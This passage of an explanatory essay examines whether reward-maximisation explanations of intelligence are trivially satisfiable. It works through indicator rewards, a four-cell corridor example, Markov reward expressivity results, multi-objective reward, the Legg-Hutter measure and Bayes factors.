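# Do reward-maximisation explanations of intelligence explain anything? Triviality, rival accounts and testable versions

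## What does it mean to explain an ability by reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn, by trial and error, to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and robots that grasp objects. Some of its leading researchers also treat it as a theory of intelligence in general. On their view, an animal or a machine can see, remember, plan or talk because those abilities help it obtain reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021), the best-known statement of this view, proposes that the single goal of maximising reward could account for most or all of the abilities that researchers study as intelligence.

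Critics reply that one can give this kind of explanation for any behaviour, clever or stupid, and that it therefore explains nothing. The strength of this objection depends on what "maximising reward" means, and the phrase has a precise meaning and some looser ones.

### The basic terms

A reinforcement-learning problem has two parts. The *agent* is whatever makes the decisions, and the *environment* is everything else. Silver and colleagues count even the agent's body as part of the environment. In their squirrel example, the brain is the agent, and the paws, the tree and the neighbouring squirrels all belong to the environment. The two parts interact in a loop in which the agent receives an observation and outputs an action, and the environment responds with a new observation.

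A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from its situation or history. For a warehouse robot at a junction between two aisles, "turn left at the junction" is a policy. So is "turn left unless the left aisle was blocked yesterday", which depends on the robot's history as well as its present position. Neither rule refers to reward. A policy specifies what the agent does, but not what purpose, if any, the agent has in doing it.

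A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each situation, or to each pair of situation and action. The robot's owner might set 1 for picking up a small parcel, 5 for a large one and 0 for everything else. Rewards can be much sparser. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, received 0 at every move until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

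Since actions have delayed effects, what counts is the total over time. Researchers often use a *discounted total*, in which later rewards weigh less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the small parcel lies one step to the left of the junction and the large one four steps to the right, and the robot's shift ends with the first pick-up. Turning left gives a total of 1. Turning right gives three steps of nothing and then γ³ × 5. With γ at 0.9 that comes to about 3.6, and with γ at 0.5 to about 0.6. (Discounting is a choice. One can also add up rewards over a fixed number of steps, or take the average reward per step.)

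An *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats on expected total reward, for a given reward function and environment. "Expected" means averaged over chance. If a colleague has already taken the large parcel on half of all days, the expected total for turning right falls by half. Without the colleague, turning right is optimal at γ = 0.9 and turning left is optimal at γ = 0.5. So we can't tell from the robot's behaviour alone whether turning left is optimal. We first have to specify the rewards, the environment and how the rewards are added up.

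### Two hypotheses with similar names

The older of the two claims is Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single number that the agent receives. This means that any goal can be expressed as a reward function, so that maximising the reward is the same as achieving the goal. Such a function is easy to write for the warehouse and easier still for Go, but harder for goals that people find difficult to put on one scale. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a single number forces a ranking between any two outcomes, whereas some philosophers hold that goods such as happiness and justice cannot be ranked against each other. They count the hypothesis among the field's dogmas, but concede that the label is unfair because Sutton presented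 it as a hypothesis and it has guided a great deal of successful research.

The 2021 article's *reward-is-enough hypothesis* is that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ...". On this view, an agent has these abilities because they help it collect reward from its environment. Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing this with the reward hypothesis, which speculates that rewards can represent every goal. The reward-is-enough hypothesis takes any one goal already expressed as a reward and concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing it, without anyone having specified them.

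Either claim could be true without the other. Perhaps every goal can be written as a reward, but pursuing most of them produces only a set of narrow tricks. Or perhaps some human ideals can't be expressed as numbers, but hunger can, and it is enough to produce perception and memory. An argument about whether justice can be expressed as a number therefore doesn't settle whether reward explains the squirrel's abilities.

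A definition of intelligence connects the two. The computer scientist John McCarthy called intelligence the "computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) note that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as McCarthy says, and goals are rewards, as Sutton's hypothesis says, then solving reinforcement learning is sufficient to build an AI. Sutton reasons this way himself. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with Stephen Hanson, he said that a system with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". He still held this view in 2025, when a profile in the magazine *Edify* quoted him as equating intelligence with working out how to get reward from an environment.

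But if the link holds by definition, it is not a discovery about squirrels or people. The 2021 article has to add a claim that could have been false, and it adds one about environments.

### The squirrel and the pebble collector

Silver and colleagues suggest that we may understand a squirrel's behaviour as maximising satiation, or equivalently as minimising hunger. To do this, the squirrel needs perception to tell good nuts from bad, motor control to collect them, planning to choose where to hide them, and memory to find them again. It also needs some social intelligence, because other squirrels steal, and bluffing about where its nuts are hidden helps it keep more of them. Maximising one reward in a wood with rivals and changing weather therefore requires all these abilities, without anyone setting the squirrel a separate task for each.

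This argument depends mostly on the environment. Nuts vary in size and shape, they lie on leaves or branches or under snow, and the squirrel's own body changes with age and injury. With the same reward in a bare cage with a full food bowl, the squirrel would need hardly any of those abilities. "Reward is enough" makes the same point with a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, and the abilities it lists for the robot range from recognising dirty utensils to encouraging small children to make less mess.

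Silver and colleagues argue that the emergence of intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward. On their view, the reward need not be carefully designed, because many different rewards would lead to similar abilities in a rich enough world. In their example, an agent receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To do well, it may have to classify pebbles, find its way to beaches and understand how tides shift the stones. To do better, it may have to persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry rock and shape new pebbles from it, or found a company that does all this at scale.

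The strength of this explanation depends on how well the agent has to do. An agent that picks up a bucketful of pebbles on the nearest beach each morning earns reward without a theory of tides. It would need a company or a quarry only to get close to the most pebbles anyone could collect. The inference from reward to an ability is therefore strongest when the reward is very high and the environment is demanding, and it weakens as the reward becomes more modest. "Reward is enough" restricts its claim to agents that perform well, but it does not specify how well, and it says only that the squirrel must "presumably" have the abilities listed. The list is an illustration, and to turn it into evidence, someone would have to show that a squirrel that can't bluff goes hungrier than one that can.

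Explaining an ability by reward, if it worked, would show why an animal has that ability at all. Silver and colleagues contrast this with the older practice of giving each ability its own goal. A researcher who studies perception as object recognition, or language as the parsing of sentences, can describe exactly what the ability does, for example that it distinguishes crocodiles from logs. On the reward account, animals have this ability because those that mistake crocodiles for logs get eaten. Biologists explain hearts in the same way, by the need to move blood. Silver and colleagues claim two further advantages. An ability that serves a larger goal may turn out broader than its textbook definition (perception in real life includes feeling for a sharp object in a pocket). Abilities that all serve one goal are also integrated from the start, whereas separately built modules have to be joined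 afterwards.

The main example in "Reward is enough" is Go. Earlier programmers studied openings, the shape of groups of stones, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own methods, and found it very hard to combine the results. AlphaZero had only the reward for winning and learned all of these together, including opening sequences that were new to human players. This is good evidence that one reward can be enough for many skills inside one game. The paper describes such examples as far narrower than the environments that animals face.

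The article also makes a bolder conjecture that a sufficiently powerful agent that *learns* to maximise reward by trial and error in a rich environment would in practice develop general intelligence. The hypothesis itself assumes nothing about how the agent works or where its policy came from. When Hanson complained in the AIhub interview that the article said too little about how agents build internal models of the world, Sutton answered that it could not say more because it was about the problem, not methods of solving it.

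### Three things "it maximises reward" can mean

Someone who says of a system that it maximises reward may have any of three different facts in mind.

The system may be *trained by reward*, which means that a learning rule changed it according to the rewards it received. This is a fact about the system's past, and it is true of AlphaZero.

A system's behaviour may be *describable as maximising a reward*. This means that what the system does fits some reward function that an observer has written down. The system need not have been trained, and the reward need not exist outside the observer's description. Hanson suggested to Sutton that a furnace, if people praised it for keeping the room warm, would be maximising reward. Sutton objected that a thermostat has instructions to drive an error to zero, while a reward maximiser has to find out for itself what to do. His objection is fair, but it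 concerns how the furnace came by its behaviour, and "it maximises comfort" still describes that behaviour quite well.

Or the system may *pursue reward*, meaning that it represents reward internally and picks actions because it expects them to bring more reward. This is a claim about how the system chooses internally.

People easily assume that an agent trained by reward will pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner gives the standard warning against this assumption. He describes a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as "if there is rubbish in view, grab it", and after enough presses the robot is good at clearing rubbish. If the robot then learns that the button exists and what it does, it will not necessarily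 try to seize the button. The presses strengthened routines about rubbish, and thoughts about the button played no part in the actions that were rewarded. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into the agent, but the agent need not come to want reward.

Turner argues that training need not produce agents that aim at reward, even though it selects for agents that get a lot of it. In his example, an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a certain goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally strongly for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things, so selection alone doesn't determine which of them the agent will end up pursuing. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it.

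Turner proposes to tell the cases apart by asking whether the agent would reliably choose the reward without the completed task over the completed task without the reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would. His test is based on choices and does not require an explicit representation of reward, so it is somewhat broader than pursuit as defined above, but it addresses the same question.

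In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay's warning to model-free policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly in response to rewards and keep no model of the environment to plan with. The writer Gwern Branwen had objected, according to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. The objection seems right for agents that plan. A program that simulates several courses of action and takes the one with the highest predicted reward is pursuing reward in a fairly literal sense. We therefore have to find out case by case whether a system trained by reward also pursues it.

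Of the three, the squirrel story needs the claim about history, either of learning or of natural selection. If hunger is to be the reason that squirrels remember their stores, then remembering must have led to eating better, and eating better must have affected how that squirrel, or its descendants, later behaved. An observer's description cannot show that this happened, however well it fits the behaviour. Nor does the story require pursuit, since a squirrel need not have its lifetime satiation in mind. The wording of the hypothesis, "can be understood as", suggests mere description, but "Reward is enough" grants that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour and says it means something much stronger. Its discussion of *why* abilities arise supports the stronger reading.

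### General intelligence and conditioned skill

If reward did shape the system, as claimed, the process might have produced either of two quite different things.

One is *general intelligence*, the ability to achieve many different goals in many different circumstances, including new ones. The other is *conditioned skill*: competence built by strengthening rewarded responses, which does not adjust when goals or consequences change. Imagine two robots in the warehouse, both trained with the same rewards until both turn right at the junction and fetch the large parcel every time. One has built up a map of the aisles and a record of what lies where. In the other, training has strengthened the response "at the junction, turn right", and nothing more. On an ordinary day they behave alike and earn exactly the same. Then the owner announces that only small parcels are wanted today. The robot with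 the map can work out that it should go left. The other turns right as before, and will go on doing so unless someone retrains it. (The robot with the map is still a long way from general intelligence, since it knows one warehouse, but it differs from its neighbour in the relevant direction.)

Sutton would object to treating this as a choice between two categories. When Hanson asked him whether a cat has general intelligence if it learns all sorts of strange behaviours to get food, he replied that the ability to achieve goals comes in degrees, and that cats have a good deal of it. That seems right, and a single animal may well be flexible about food and rigid about everything else. The two accounts are best applied to one ability at a time, by asking whether it is part of something that would carry over to new goals or a set of responses that happened to be rewarded.

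Silver and colleagues expect generality because, they argue, an animal must forage, fight and flee over a long and varied life, and no fixed set of responses could cover everything it will meet. They also distinguish their position from behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by stimuli, responses and reinforcement, because a reinforcement-learning agent may build and use internal states. The hypothesis does not require it to do so, however, and both warehouse robots are reinforcement-learning agents. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the article's central claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that the article kept repeating it instead of offering specific evidence.

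The charge is harsh, given the example of Go, but it raises a definite question. A defender of general intelligence and someone who thinks Hanson's cat is a bundle of conditioned habits can both say that the cat maximises reward. Does that statement support either view over the other?

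## Can every behaviour be described as maximising some reward?

If "the cat maximises reward" would have been true whatever the cat did, it cannot support one view of the cat over another. A claim is *trivially satisfiable* when we can make it fit any observation by choosing some part of it, in this case the reward function. If nothing limits that choice, a short proof shows that any agent with a fixed rule of action maximises some reward. Most of the disagreement is about which limits are reasonable and whether the proof still works under them.

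### Two rewards that always fit

Take any deterministic policy π, meaning one that always picks the same action in the same situation. Its *indicator reward* is the reward function that pays 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else:

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

Here s is the situation and a is the action. No agent can earn more than 1 per step, so no total can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). An agent that follows π earns this maximum from every starting point. An agent whose policy differs from π in some situation earns 0 when it acts there and can't make up the loss later, because it can earn at most 1 on each later step. So π is the only optimal policy. The proof uses no facts about π or the environment, so it applies equally to a chess champion and a robot that drives into a wall.

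The word "only" depends on comparing totals from every situation. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) compare totals from a single starting point. They note that two policies then tie if they differ only in situations the agent never reaches.

An even simpler example is a reward that is always zero. Every policy earns nothing, so every policy is optimal. This complicates inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and that set always includes the zero reward. *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction to the method, calls such answers "just silly", but the bare claim that an agent maximises some reward does not exclude them.

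### A corridor with sixteen policies

Suppose an agent is in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. In each cell it can move left (L) or right (R), and a move into an end wall leaves it in place. Two choices in each of four cells give 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies. We write each policy as four letters, so RRLL means "right in cells 1 and 2, left in cells 3 and 4".

The policy LRLR looks purposeless. An agent that follows it from cell 1 pushes against the wall for ever, and one that starts in cell 2 shuttles between cells 2 and 3. Under LRLR's own indicator reward, with γ at 0.9, an agent that always follows the policy earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that deviates only on the first step earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The same calculation works for the other fifteen policies, each with its own indicator reward. All 16 are reward maximisers, so if we are told only that the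 agent in the corridor maximises reward, we learn nothing about where it will go.

Suppose instead that we allow only reward functions that pay 1 for every step spent in one named cell and 0 for steps spent elsewhere. Then these are the policies that are optimal from every starting cell:

| Rewarded cell | Optimal policies |
|---|---|
| 1 | LLLL |
| 2 | RLLL, RRLL |
| 3 | RRLL, RRRL |
| 4 | RRRR |

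The middle cells have two optimal policies each because an agent there has no wall to push against, so it has to step out and come back, which it can do on either side. The table contains five different policies, and the other 11 cannot be optimal for any permitted reward. All five have the agent go right up to some point and left beyond it. An agent that goes left in one cell and right in the next cell to the right, as in LRLR, is therefore not maximising a reward of this kind.

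The claim loses content again as we relax the restriction. Allowing equal rewards in two cells adds one policy, LLRR, which is optimal when both end cells are rewarded. If we allow equal rewards in all four cells, the reward is constant and the claim again permits all sixteen policies. "The agent maximises reward" meant the same in each version. Only the list of permitted rewards changed, so the claim got all its content from that list.

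### Goals that no memoryless reward can express

So far we have fitted rewards to one policy at a time. But people who set goals often accept several policies and reject the rest, and then a fitting reward may not exist.

The result concerns *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the agent's present state, its action and perhaps the next state. Abel and colleagues prove that for some environments and some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal. Their main example has two states and two actions, like a cleaning robot that alternates between two rooms and can use a red or a blue cloth in each. To avoid spreading dirt, the owner wants a different cloth in each room, but doesn't mind which goes where. The acceptable policies are therefore red in the first room and blue in the second, or the reverse.

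Suppose some Markov reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. The highest total the robot can still earn from a given room is a fixed number. A cloth is an optimal choice in that room if its immediate reward, plus γ times the highest total available from the next room, equals that number. This sum does not depend on which cloth the robot uses in the other room. Because red-then-blue is optimal, red is an optimal choice in the first room and blue in the second. Because blue-then-red is also optimal, so are blue in the first room and red in the second. Both cloths are therefore optimal choices in both rooms, which makes red-red and blue-blue optimal too, although the owner wanted to exclude them.

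Abel and colleagues show that a different discount, or a different layout of the environment, does not help. They also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings some of the sets had no matching reward, and failures became more common as the policies in a set became less alike. A goal may also have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having a single reward that works in all of them. (Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the theorem as if every finite environment contained an inexpressible goal. That is too strong. In an environment with one state, a reward can make any set of actions optimal.)

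*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact test for whether a set of policies can be the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward. It can if and only if there is a list of permitted actions for each state such that the set contains exactly the policies that always choose from those lists. The reward in the proof gives 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other, which is the indicator reward shifted down by 1 and extended to allow several actions per state. In the corridor, each cell has three possible lists (left only, right only, or either), so 3⁴ = 81 sets of policies pass the test. The 16 policies form 65,535 non-empty sets, so fewer than one in 800 passes, although any single policy can be the only optimal one.

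The same test excludes some randomised behaviour. No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if the mixture is optimal, so is playing rock every time.

These results answer only part of the charge of triviality. If goals like the robot owner's count as goals, then the reward hypothesis, read as a claim about Markov rewards, is false and therefore not trivial. But an observer who watches one agent sees at most one policy, and a deterministic policy always maximises its indicator reward, so the claim that this agent maximises some reward is still trivial.

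We could also let the reward depend on what happened earlier. A reward of 1 whenever the cloth differs from the one used in the previous room expresses the owner's goal perfectly. But if rewards can depend on the whole history, then any rule an agent follows, even one that depends on the whole history, maximises some reward. Allowing these rewards therefore covers more goals but excludes less behaviour.

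### The conditions for a goal to fit into a reward

Bowling and colleagues identify which goals a Markov reward can represent, starting from preferences instead of policies. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, and a goal is a preference between lotteries over histories. In their notation, A ≿ B means that lottery A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that they are equally good. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise, and t·A is the single experience t followed by A. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent a preference if and only if the preference meets five conditions.

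| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A | Any two prospects are comparable. |
| Transitivity | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C | Preferences do not run in circles. |
| Independence | A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for 0 < p < 1 | Adding the same side-prospect to both options changes nothing. |
| Continuity | If A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p | Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle. |
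| Temporal γ-indifference | (t·A + γ(t)B)/(1 + γ(t)) ~ (t·B + γ(t)A)/(1 + γ(t)) | Putting the same experience first multiplies the gap between two futures by γ(t). |

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk, and the fifth is new. If all five hold, there is a reward r and a discount γ (which may vary with the experience, between 0 and 1) such that the value of a history builds up one step at a time:

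u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here h is the rest of the history, and an empty history has value 0. The preferences therefore also determine the discount, whereas in the corridor example we picked 0.9 ourselves.

The two-cloth goal breaks the fifth condition. Of the two futures "blue in the second room" and "red in the second room", blue is better if the robot has just used red in the first room, and red is better if it has just used blue. But under the condition, an earlier experience can only shrink the gap between two futures or leave it unchanged. It can't reverse which future is better, because γ(t) is never negative.

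The first four conditions alone guarantee that some reward exists. We can set the reward for each step to the amount that step adds to the value of the history so far. But the agent or its designer must remember the whole history to compute that reward, and Bowling and colleagues add the fifth condition to avoid this requirement.

The five conditions exclude many goals, but no deterministic policy like those in the corridor example. An indicator reward is a Markov reward, so the preferences it represents satisfy all five conditions. An agent that values only following LRLR therefore counts as rational by this standard.

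Bowling and colleagues observe that if a goal is defined as just a list of acceptable policies, little computation remains beyond "simply executing a goal's defining policy", and surely intelligence involves more than that. They therefore define goals without reference to any environment, so that an agent still has to work out how to achieve its goal in its environment. Abel and Ho make a related point with a runner who wants to avoid injury. If she learns that regular stretching prevents injury, she will add it to her routine. An indicator reward for her old routine would give her no reason to change it, since it rewards the routine whether or not she gets injured.

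### Can one number hold several objectives?

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to "Reward is enough" on different grounds. An animal has to eat, drink, avoid pain and find a mate, and these aims conflict. Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single number can't represent these aims adequately, and that researchers should model reward as a list of numbers, one for each aim.

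Silver and colleagues had already answered that a single reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". For example, the reward could be twice the food score plus three times the safety score. Vamplew and colleagues accept this but point out that weighted sums cannot pick out every reasonable compromise. A taxi might have three driving styles: one that scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, one that scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a moderate one that scores 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, one of the two extreme styles always scores at least 5, while the moderate style always scores 4. No weights will select the moderate style, although a passenger who judges a ride by its worse score would choose it.

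This is a good argument against weighted sums, but a weaker one against using a single number. If we rate each style by the smaller of its two scores, the ratings are 0, 0 and 4, and the moderate style wins. The difficulty returns when scores build up over a long journey, because the smaller of two totals is not a sum of rewards that each depend only on the current step. A reward that expresses it must also depend on earlier steps.

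Strict priorities are harder to represent as reward. Suppose someone puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties. They prefer a safe fast ride (A) to a safe slow ride (B), and B to a crash (C). Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. But any chance of a crash makes the gamble worse than B, and with no chance of a crash the gamble is just A, which is better than B. So maximising the expected value of a single number cannot represent this preference. If no chance is involved and there are finitely many possible outcomes, a large enough weight on safety gives the same ranking. It is unclear how often people hold such a preference, since someone who gave safety absolute priority would refuse every taxi ride because of the risk of a crash.

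Limits on expected harm cause a similar problem. Suppose a firm maximises speed subject to a cap on the expected number of accidents. A reckless plan may exceed the cap, but a coin toss between that plan and a very safe one may stay below the cap. Bowling and colleagues show that a rule of this form can reverse a preference between two options when each is mixed with the same third option, which violates independence.

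Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that a single signal could not combine pain, which requires an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours or days. That conclusion seems too quick, because a reward function can depend on how hungry or badly hurt the animal is. They argue more convincingly that an agent that keeps separate records for each objective can adapt almost at once when its priorities change, while one that has only ever received the total has little information to adapt with. This is a reason to expect separate signals in a flexible animal, whether or not a single number could express its goals.

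Critics can consistently say that reward fails to express some goals and that it fits every behaviour, because the first claim is about preferences and the second is about policies. A squirrel torn between hunger and fear may have preferences that no single reward represents. It still either leaves the tree or stays in it, and its behaviour maximises an indicator reward that gives 1 for what it does and 0 for anything else.

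### Thermostats, rocks and shared outcomes

People discussing AI risk online have had much the same argument about *utility functions*, which assign numbers to outcomes just as reward functions assign them to steps. One side held that even a thermostat maximises utility, because one can write a function that scores each switch setting for each temperature reading. The other side asked for that function, but the only one they could find was equivalent to the indicator reward, giving 1 to whatever the thermostat does and 0 to everything else.

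The same construction applies to things that do not act at all. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* notes that every object in the universe perfectly maximises a function that "assigns 1 to all of the actual causal consequences of its behavior". A rock is the extreme case. It can do only one thing, so it has only one policy, which is optimal for every reward function.

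The argument arose because some writers had used theorems about rational choice to argue that advanced AI would be dangerously goal-seeking. Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, sets out the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's counterargument that any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility for some utility function. Grace's example is a creature that just twitches on the ground. Without further assumptions, the theorems therefore can't show that an AI will pursue anything we would recognise as a goal.

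Defenders of utility functions can reasonably reply that a utility function over outcomes has to fit many choices at once, and that the same outcomes appear in several of those choices. Suppose someone picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. No assignment of numbers fits all three choices, since the apple would need a higher number than itself. With three fruits there are 8 possible patterns of choice between pairs, and 6 of them fit a ranking. The proportion falls quickly as the number of fruits grows. Ten fruits form 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion patterns, and only about 3.6 million of these fit a ranking, or roughly one in ten million. So the claim that someone's choices among ten fruits maximise utility rules out nearly all the possible patterns. Economists test claims of this kind under the name of revealed preference.

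But the reply works only if an apple counts as the same outcome each time. A defender of the fruit-chooser can say that an apple taken instead of a banana differs from an apple refused in favour of a cherry, or that Tuesday's apple differs from Monday's. Then no outcome occurs twice, and any pattern of choices can be described as maximising some reward. Whether the claim rules out any behaviour depends on what we agree to treat as the same outcome, just as in the corridor example it depended on which cells could carry a reward.

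Once we specify which outcomes matter, we can test whether even the thermostat maximises utility. Suppose its utility depends only on how close the room is to 19 degrees. This fits its behaviour on ordinary days. But suppose someone connects the switch to a cooler instead of a heater. A device that chose whichever setting brought the room closest to 19 degrees would leave the cooler off in a cold room. The thermostat turns it on and leaves it on. The temperature-based description is therefore wrong, even though the less informative indicator reward still fits perfectly.

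### Averaging over every environment

An indicator reward is designed to fit one policy, so perhaps we should ask how well an agent does across all environments and rewards. A policy like LRLR would do well under its own indicator reward and badly under most others. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence based on this idea, and their measure fits our earlier definition of general intelligence.

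The Legg-Hutter measure of a policy π is a weighted average:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

The sum runs over all computable environments ν, each with its own rewards. V(π, ν) is the expected discounted total reward that policy π earns in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates ν. Simpler environments get more weight, and an environment that needs ten extra bits gets about a thousandth as much. Program length depends on the programming language, so to fix K we have to choose a *reference machine*, a universal computer on which the programs run.

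The choice of reference machine hardly matters when a system that weights hypotheses in the same way is used only to predict a sequence, because changing the machine changes the bound on its errors by at most a constant. It can matter a great deal for the intelligence measure. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, a reference machine can be chosen that brings the policy's score as close as desired to the highest possible.

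Their construction gives great weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the favoured policy, and gives zero reward for ever after its first deviation. This is a harsher version of the indicator reward, and it is harder to notice because it is in the weights. If the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, some reference machine makes every policy optimal, just as the zero reward does.

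Leike and Hutter prove that the agent with the highest score on one machine can also come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on another. This agent, AIXI, is defined as maximising the average for a given machine, and is too demanding for any real computer to run. In one of their examples, a single environment has a weight of 0.999, and the agent's first action there leads either to full reward for ever or to none. Every policy then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action.

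A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion doesn't require weighting the environments. However, Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets it in the class of all computable environments, because for any rival policy there is an environment that rewards the original and punishes the rival.

None of this makes the measure trivial once we have fixed a machine. Policies then get different scores, and an agent can turn out to be worse than its admirers supposed. But even then a high score is compatible with a very unintelligent mechanism. Leike and Hutter show that a policy can come as close as we like to the top by looking up AIXI's actions in a stored table for the first k steps, and doing anything at all afterwards. (The table would need an entry for every history that could occur in those steps,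 so no trained animal has anything like it.)

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory criterion that excludes them. One possible criterion is that the new machine and an ordinary one can imitate each other with short programs, but a machine that favours a simple policy can meet it. The ordinary machine can imitate the biased one with a short program because a simple policy takes few bits to describe. In the other direction, the biased machine may need only about ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one when its bias keeps AIXI to the favoured policy until expected reward falls to a thousandth of the maximum. The criterion also requires someone to choose the ordinary machine. Anyone using the measure as evidence about an agent therefore has to name the machine before seeing how the agent behaves.

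## Why can both sides of a dispute claim the same reward story?

Suppose two people disagree about the cat that Hanson described to Sutton. One thinks it has general intelligence, and the other thinks it is a bundle of conditioned habits. Someone then points out that the cat's behaviour maximises some reward. This supports neither view, because some reward would fit whatever the cat did, so both people can accept it without changing their minds.

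### Evidence that moves nobody

A *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival:

Bayes factor = P(observation, if general intelligence) / P(observation, if conditioned skill)

To update our opinion, we multiply our starting odds by this factor. Suppose we start out thinking conditioned skill is three times as likely as general intelligence, so the odds on general intelligence are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The observation "some reward function fits the cat's behaviour" has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the factor is 1/1 = 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 3. Finding a fitting reward for each of a thousand cats would also leave the odds unchanged, because each observation multiplies them by 1.

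Now suppose someone moves the food, and the cat still finds it quickly. Using invented numbers, let the probability of this be 0.8 if the cat has general intelligence and 0.1 if it has only conditioned skill. The factor is 8, so the odds become 8 to 3 and our confidence in general intelligence rises from 25% to about 73%. The experiment could raise our confidence only because it could also have lowered it. If the cat had gone back to the old place and given up, the factor would have been 0.2/0.9, and our confidence would have fallen to about 7%.

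In real disputes, people argue about the 0.8 and the 0.1. A sceptic who thinks a well-trained animal would find the food 60% of the time gets a factor of only 1.3. The probabilities for "some reward fits" aren't open to dispute, because the indicator reward guarantees that both are 1.

The same holds when the dispute is about reward itself. One possible rival to Silver and colleagues' reward-is-enough hypothesis is that perception, language and memory each develop in pursuit of a separate goal. Some reward would fit the behaviour even if this rival were true, so finding one doesn't favour either hypothesis.

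### The price of flexibility

A claim that fits every policy also predicts each one only weakly, and we can calculate how weakly for the four-cell corridor. If we allow the agent any reward at all, all 16 policies remain possible, and if we treat them as equally likely, each has probability 1/16. If someone else announces in advance that the reward is in cell 4, the policy RRRR gets probability 1 and the others get 0. A third person says that the reward is equally likely to be in any of the four cells, and that the agent picks at random between equally good policies.

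| Claim about the agent | Probability of RRRR | Probability of RLLL | Probability of LRLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| It maximises some reward | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| The reward is in one unknown cell | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| The reward is in cell 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent always goes right, the observation favours "cell 4" over "some reward" by a factor of 16. Any other behaviour rules out "cell 4" but is compatible with "some reward". The flexible claim can therefore be better supported than the more specific ones, but only when the evidence has ruled them out.

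Suppose the agent has no purpose, and its builder tossed a coin for each cell to decide whether it would go left or right there. Every policy then has probability 1/16, the same as in the first row. So whatever the agent does, we can't use it to tell "it maximises some reward, and we have no idea which" from "its rule came from coin tosses".

It matters whether someone names the reward before or after seeing the behaviour. A person who watches the agent go right and then says the reward must have been in cell 4 would have named cell 1 if it had gone left. That person was actually making the flexible claim, so we should use the probability that goes with that claim. Most reward stories about squirrels and people are told after the behaviour, so we need to ask which other rewards the storyteller would have accepted.

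### The same behaviour from a lookup table

So far the two accounts of the cat have differed in what they predict. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a case in which an intelligent speaker and an unintelligent machine behave identically. The machine's programmers have stored every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine always replies sensibly, but Block held that it is about as intelligent as a toaster, and that the only intelligence it shows is its programmers'. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

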